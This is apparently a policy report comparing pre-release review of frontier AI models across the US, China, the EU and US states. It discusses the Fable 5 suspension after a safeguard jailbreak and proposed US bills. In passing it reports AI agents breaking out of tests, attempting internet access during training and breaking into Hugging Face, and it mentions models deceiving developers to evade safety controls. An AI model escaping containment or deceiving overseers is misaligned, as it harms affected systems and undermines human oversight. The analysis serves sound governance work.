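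The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified any of this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions from a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he wouldn't confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

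Anthropic first objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. After examining Amazon's report, the company tested whether other models could do the same things. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, the suspension denied attackers very little. The company also said that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

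That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's answer, although CAISI may have done those tests after the letter went out, or may have thought that even strong safeguards left too much risk. Anthropic's comparison shows only that this use of the jailbreak was harmless. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls the best model there is for finding and exploiting software flaws, so an official who had just learned of a hole in the filters might reasonably have worried about what else could get through. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. A published assessment from CAISI would have helped settle the matter.

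Critics mostly objected to how the government acted. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that the suspension resulted from a call from another company to officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. He also suspects unequal treatment, because the government took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable. He bases that judgment on a comparison of the two models' programming skills, which doesn't establish that they were equally dangerous. In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delay the full public launch, and the company did. Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite what OpenAI thought optimal.

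Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies when it should be writing rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic holds a similar view and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

### Export law as a brake

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that these letters don't need their approval and that this one hadn't gone through an interagency review. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier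 model.

The letter's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

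The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. The essay calls this reply unconvincing because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes, with effort, recover the original code from it. The essay also points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

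No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic got the models back by negotiating. The letter had taken effect immediately, so any appeal would have had to proceed with the models already switched off.

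Even if it is lawful, export control is a strange way to decide on releases. The letter didn't prohibit Americans from using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. Once companies can do this reliably, an identical letter would leave the model available to all Americans, including criminals. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they probably wouldn't cover published weights.

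The episode changed what "voluntary" means in Executive Order 14409. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licence. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the suspension didn't contradict the order. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's route. A developer can still decline the review, but it now knows that it may receive a letter three days after launch. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems fair, although a real licensing system would publish its criteria and decide before the release.

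### The government's testers

CAISI's condition matters if the government assesses models there. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents.

CAISI can test a model but can't block its release, and it gets access through agreements with developers. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require the government to publish what it found. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also offered the government earlier access, engineers to work beside its evaluators and a lot of computing power. That would allow better tests but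 make a small agency more dependent on the developer.

The agency is small. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Sexton, citing a paper from May, gives $15 million, though the two figures may count different things. Sexton wants at least $100 million for the agency. For comparison, Kessler's bureau was asking Congress for $301 million for export enforcement alone.

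CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By August, Congress was asking why the agency had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the agency tests, had called for it to get more money and support.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the agency. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury awkward findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testers more influence and perhaps more money. The testers could gain that influence and still find it harder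 to publish something the president dislikes. Regular publication would be a useful safeguard, because outsiders could see when a report was late or its conclusions didn't match its data. Publication has been halted, which makes the new reporting line more worrying.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise to check their own work in four layers:

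1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An outside auditor that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes the company fix what they find.

Unlike the executive order, the Accord covers training, which is when OpenAI's agents first tried to reach the internet. It names biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But each company hires its own auditor, and nobody outside the company decides whether a model is ready for release.

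No one can enforce the Accord directly either. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It may still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. A company that advertised outside audits but never carried them out might face a deception case, though no regulator has tested the idea.

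By November, the administration hadn't explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. On December 3 its officials met the signatories and agreed on some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, four months after the signing. Until then, a company could release a new frontier model before any auditor had looked at its controls without breaking the Accord.

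## Laws that require something of a developer before release

The White House Accord has no legal force, but developers already have legal duties before they release a model in China, the European Union or California. China comes closest to requiring permission. The EU and the American states mostly require documents, and a developer can release the model without waiting for anyone to read them.

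### Filing a chatbot in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees companies that offer chatbots, image generators or similar services to the public in mainland China. Under rules in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. According to Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, the regulator applies these rules through two procedures. A company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model completes a national filing, while one whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed completes a lighter registration with a local office.

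According to a legal guide by 高, the national filing usually has to cover where the model and its training data came from, what the service can do, and how the company will control content and other risks. Registration mainly records who runs the app and which model it uses. Writing prompts for a filed model, or connecting it to a company's own documents, doesn't normally require a new filing. Substantial retraining may, but the rules don't define how much counts.

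A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, indicates what the assessment involves. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

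These pass marks measure a model's output, so a model could pass all three tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. The focus on output suits a government worried about political speech. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content.

A company can't lawfully open a covered service to the public until its filing is complete. Officials can ask for changes and withhold the filing number until they are satisfied, so in practice the procedure works much like a licence, though the word "filing" suggests a notification. Sabio warns that companies that leave the filing until the end of development may find that their foreign model or corporate structure can't be approved at all.

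Companies had completed 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of April were 868 and 530, so the regulator was completing about two national filings a day. At that rate, officials are unlikely to be studying each service as closely as UK AISI studied Astra, though they may spend longer on the leading models. The totals don't show how many models or companies China has, because one company can file several services.

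The same regulator supervises the service afterwards. Apps must display their model's name and its filing or registration number, so users and inspectors can spot apps that have skipped the procedure. In April 2026 the regulator began a national campaign against misuse of AI, and missing filings were among its first targets. 高 reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, though this figure includes other violations.

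Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes an emergency guide for companies in which China's cybersecurity standards committee sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Providers should immediately report more serious incidents, such as a large data leak, if five occur within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they could harm society.

In China, therefore, the same body can hold back a release and act after it. But the filing rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train, test and use a model internally, or offer it only to foreigners, without filing anything. If a Chinese developer's agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the filing rules would not apply at that stage, but China's general cybersecurity laws would.

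### What the European Commission receives

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duty to notify officials depends on training compute, so they may hear of a model while it is still in training. The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The details of how to do this are mostly in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, rather than in the Act. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises to send a Safety and Security Model Report for each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with these models. The report describes the model, how the developer tested it, what risks the developer found and what it did about them. Signatories must normally include the work of independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one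 they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

The most useful part for a reviewer may be the developer's explanation of why it thinks it can go ahead, which has to include the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if a company argued that Fable 5 was safe because its filters stopped hacking requests, it would have to acknowledge that a reliable way round the filters would invalidate the argument. These conditions resemble the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues want for audits.

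The developer should send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version instead and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version covers the reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the risks. If a company launched a model on October 1, 2026, its full account of the tests could arrive on October 22, three weeks after Europeans started using the model.

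The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. But the developer can't treat silence as a finding that the model is safe. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, still have to obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It will often begin with a request for information, possibly after informal talks with the developer. If the answers aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

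The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access, which gives its information requests more force than an outside evaluator's request for the same documents.

An official worried by a notification could question the company before the launch, and a sensible company might delay until it had answered. But the official would have to act in time, because the model can go on sale while officials are busy, short of staff or undecided.

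Schwab and colleagues discuss the more sceptical view of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that Europe has repeatedly delayed the Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He thinks countries without frontier developers would do better to govern how people use AI. The Commission's powers are too new to tell whether he is right. If he is, the Act's strongest powers will matter less than whether the Commission is willing to use them against an American company during a trade dispute.

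### California's reports

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report with each release of a frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the company must publish a framework explaining how it manages that risk. Several leading developers are based in California, so the law applies to them unless Congress overrides it.

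The company publishes the reports on its website. Nobody in the state government has to read one before the model comes out, and nobody can reject it. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately receives incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report required information, or makes materially false statements about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

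A large developer also has to keep the promises in its own framework. This gives the law more force than a publishing requirement alone, but someone has to discover when a developer breaks a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to detect violations and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

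Governor Newsom helped shape SB 53 by vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, write that critics objected to SB 1047's new liability for harm, its checks on cloud-computing customers and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that opponents considered the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The objection about open-source models is fair, because developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

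### Auditors, but no required audit

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy auditors. SB 813 lets California designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria and decide how to suspend or remove an organisation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

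AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. By January 1, 2029, the same agency must create a public register of these auditors, and from that date only registered auditors can do this work. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer a case to the Attorney General.

The final law bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the company during an audit. Earlier drafts, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit and barred former employees from auditing the company for a year after they left. The general rule against conflicts of interest may still cover some of these cases, but an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a laboratory can now seek one as soon as the report is finished.

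Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model in California. A company could therefore release models throughout 2029 without an audit and without breaking either law. If it did hire an auditor, it could choose which organisation to pay.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised the same concern about evaluators' contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

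### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study that Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others published in November 2026, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Requiring developers to publish information lets governments learn before deciding how much to demand. This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first law, provided that officials can check the evidence and act on it.

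The study identifies three choices that will largely determine whether they can. One is which companies the policies should cover, and another is how much detail to expect in their frameworks. If a company promises only to "consider" pausing after a bad test, it is hard to show that it broke its promise. Requiring more detail would make the promise easier to enforce, but could also encourage companies to promise less or to keep using tests that are no longer very informative.

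The third choice is how to sort the incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If developers reported every strange action by an agent to the Office of Emergency Services, its staff would struggle to find the dangerous ones. But the present definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, a catastrophe that has begun to cause harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade safety controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it unless the agents' behaviour fell under the rule on deception.

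The earlier warning signs would have been even easier to leave out. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small. An official who had seen reports of all the signs at OpenAI in May and June might have asked why the tests were continuing. China's emergency guide does have a rule for repeated incidents, but these would not have met its threshold of five in a day.

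The Carnegie study also recommends that California improve the quality of outside testing, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. One of its authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to put some of this into practice, and another has joined Anthropic.

Newsom's advisers proposed going much further. In November they recommended state safety standards and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies, which would deal with much of the "soft pressure". Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident.

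The state could also order a company to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California has no such power today. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wanted the legislature to act within 30 days, before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to continue the work. None of it was law in early December, as Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* noted before lawmakers returned on December 7.

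For now, California's strongest response to a dangerous release or test is a lawsuit. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. A court order could give the state some continuing control over how OpenAI tests its models, but Bonta filed the case four months after the break-in, and OpenAI can contest it for much longer.

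### New York's lost ban and Illinois's audit

New York nearly adopted a different kind of rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Under the ban, the developer would still have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and no official would have checked that decision before release. But the Attorney General could have sued over the release itself. By contrast, under a law that only requires publication, a company can release a model that its own report shows to be dangerous, as long as the report is truthful and the company has followed its framework. Developers had a reasonable complaint about the ban, because they would have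 had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable for a technology with few settled standards.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's model of published frameworks and reports. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. According to Engadget, large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, and from then on report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee these developers. Its officials could have more experience of continuous supervision than California's, but they can't hold back a model from release.

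Illinois goes further than either state on audits. Its law, SB 315, requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance every year from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. California's auditor laws contain no such requirement. But a yearly audit is not a review of each release. A developer that brings out a model every three months could release four between audits. If the auditor then found that the developer had skipped a promised test on the first, people would already have used that model for most of a year. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and the internal reporting of risks.

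### Britain, Australia and other countries

Britain has some of the best government testers, but no law requires developers to use them. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to put requirements on the companies building the most powerful models, but it hasn't put them into law. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. UK AISI can publish what it finds, as it did with Astra, but it can't delay a release.

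In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI, including testing before release and checks on compliance. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise it. The Medicare break-in led ministers to consider compulsory incident reporting, but this wouldn't have required anyone to examine a model before release.

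Many other governments also have bodies that evaluate models but cannot act on what they find. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost none of the evaluation bodies had that power, and only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required companies to evaluate the models they built. The World Internet Conference similarly found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

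The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Place | What the developer must do before release | Who receives it | Can that body refuse? | Who supervises afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Complete a security assessment and national filing for a covered public service, or register an app that uses a filed model | The CAC or its local office | In practice, yes | The CAC and its local offices |
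| European Union | Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk; under the voluntary code, send a model report or interim version by release | The AI Office | No, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model | The AI Office |
| California | Publish a transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework | The public | No | The Office of Emergency Services collects reports; the Attorney General can sue |
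| New York, from January 2027 | Register with the state and publish a safety framework and transparency report | The state and the public | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois | Follow rules similar to California's; the yearly audit isn't tied to a release | Independent auditors, from 2028 | No | Independent auditors check compliance once a year |
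| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | UK AISI, if the developer agrees to testing | No | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
| Australia | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nobody | No | Existing regulators, each in its own field |

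## Proposals that would let someone refuse a release

Of the governments in the table, only China's can routinely keep a model off the market until officials are satisfied with it. Several proposals would give someone in the United States a comparable power, but none had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on January 3, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

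The proposals are easiest to compare on a single release. Suppose Larkspur, an imaginary American developer, earns $20 billion a year and spends nearly as much on AI. On March 1 it finishes a model and wants to launch it the same day. The model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train and can break into software that banks use. Filters block requests for such attacks, but an outside tester got past them in three of 100 attempts. Larkspur replies that none of the three produced a working attack, while the tester thinks a patient criminal would do better. Neither can prove its claim yet, so the outcome depends largely on which of them has the burden of proof.

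### A month or two with the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

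Larkspur would therefore give the NSA its model on March 1 and wait. The agency would have until March 31 and could extend the review once, to April 30. If it recommended a stronger filter, Larkspur would generally have to install the filter before launching. If the NSA hadn't finished by the deadline, Larkspur could launch anyway.

Under deemed clearance, a model is cleared for release if the agency doesn't decide by the deadline. This stops an agency from putting off a hard decision indefinitely. But hard cases take the longest, so the rule is most likely to clear the models that officials have the most doubts about. A developer could also gain by answering questions slowly or sending thousands of pages in the final week.

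American drug law once had the same rule. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She was still doing this when news arrived that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished the rule and required the FDA's approval before a new drug could go on sale.

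The FDA still treats silence as permission at an earlier stage, when a company wants to begin testing a new drug on people. The company can usually start 30 days after it applies, unless the agency stops it. A similar compromise could work for AI. If the NSA missed its deadline, Larkspur could release the model to a few dozen vetted banks, but would need a signed decision before releasing it to everyone. The countdown to the deadline should also pause whenever the agency is waiting for an answer from the developer.

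Published descriptions of the bill don't mention a standard of proof or a special appeal. Larkspur could probably still challenge the NSA's recommendations under general administrative law, though judges tend to defer to intelligence agencies about secret threats. The descriptions also don't mention any role for the NSA between reviews, so if criminals found a reliable way round the filters a week after launch, the agency would apparently have no duty to detect it.

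Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. When he announced the bill in September, he said it wasn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). He has a good case for involving the NSA before a release, but a much weaker one for leaving the model unmonitored afterwards.

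### A private assessor and an emergency order

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let Larkspur launch on March 1 without anyone's permission. Larkspur would have to publish a report on the model by then.

Larkspur would already have an assessor, because developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO could read unredacted records and interview staff, and it would review internal use as well as released models. At least every six months it would report to the department and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to soften a draft.

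The IVO judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular kinds of behaviour, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose the IVO learns of the three successful attempts on Larkspur's filters. If they overturn its earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate, it has seven days to report this and recommend a fix. Larkspur then has seven days to reply with its plans. The bill doesn't itself penalise a company for rejecting the recommendation, though the department's rules might make some fixes compulsory.

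If the IVO instead decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The Secretary can also act without a referral. Before acting, the Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", which would do little to resolve the argument between Larkspur and the tester.

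An order could run like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkspur receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for Larkspur to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if Larkspur waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

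At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but the Secretary also decides whether the evidence is adequate. Until the order becomes final, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. After that, a federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day and, if deliberate, lead to prison.

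These powers are strong, and they also apply to training, internal use and other models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But Sexton correctly objects that the bill never requires anyone, IVO or government, to decide before release whether to block a model. The IVO's latest report might be five months old when Larkspur launched, and might concern a different model.

The bill also gives little detail about who would run the system. It assigns most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in a single line among the definitions. It has no section setting up or funding an office, a weakness that the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises. A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies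 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Asking a judge

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control.

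The company says the bill follows the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework gives lawmakers several options for blocking a model. Under one of them, the agency couldn't impose anything itself and would have to sue.

Larkspur could again launch on March 1, after testing the model and publishing the results. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. As long as it protected secrets, the evaluator could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it. METR did not have that freedom under its agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol.

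The agency could go to court on any of four grounds:

1. Larkspur hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. Larkspur's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The third ground is useful. Apollo's three days with Astra might not have been enough if Apollo had been OpenAI's only evaluator. The judge could fine Larkspur, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under the framework, an imminent danger could lead to a temporary restriction that would end unless a court upheld it within a set time.

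The fourth ground has a gap, because another suggested safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If government testers broke Larkspur's filters in April, after the evaluator had approved them, the agency would have to find some fault with the evaluator before it could sue. The safeguard would stop officials from inventing a danger, but it would also waste the knowledge of the government's best testers. It would be better to let the agency show the judge its own test results.

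Anthropic's proposal still goes further than OpenAI's, which came out eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release.

The harm threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, and "imminently" is about timing, so a judge would have to decide what probability is enough. If Larkspur's model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the possible loss would be ten times the $1 billion threshold, but the average loss would be only $10 million. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem.

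### Approval on the FDA's pattern

Under direct approval, Larkspur couldn't launch until an agency agreed. Sexton suggests that CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, could make the decision. The idea came before Congress in a 2024 Senate bill, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and prohibited companies from deploying risky models (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

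The FDA requires a drug company to show that its drug is safe and effective. The agency usually aims to decide within six to ten months of accepting an application, and the company must wait for approval even if the decision is late. If the FDA refuses, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can require further studies or withdraw the drug.

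Larkspur would have to show that the three successes in 100 attempts didn't matter, and the model would stay off the market until it did. The same agency would supervise the model after release, so a reviewer who approved it would have a reason to make sure that the monitoring worked.

The reviewer would also have a reason to be too cautious. People would blame officials for approving a model that criminals used to rob a bank, but might never identify a bank that a delayed model could have saved by finding the security flaw first. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

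| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework, with a court | Agency approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On March 1, Larkspur | Waits up to 60 days | Launches | Launches | Waits for a decision |
| If officials do nothing | It can launch after the deadline | The model stays available | The model stays available | It can't launch |
| Burden of proof | Not clear; the NSA must make recommendations | Commerce Secretary | The agency | Larkspur |
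| Appeal | Probably ordinary court review | Hearing before the Secretary, then a federal court | A judge decides first, and the loser can appeal | Agency hearing, then a federal appeals court |
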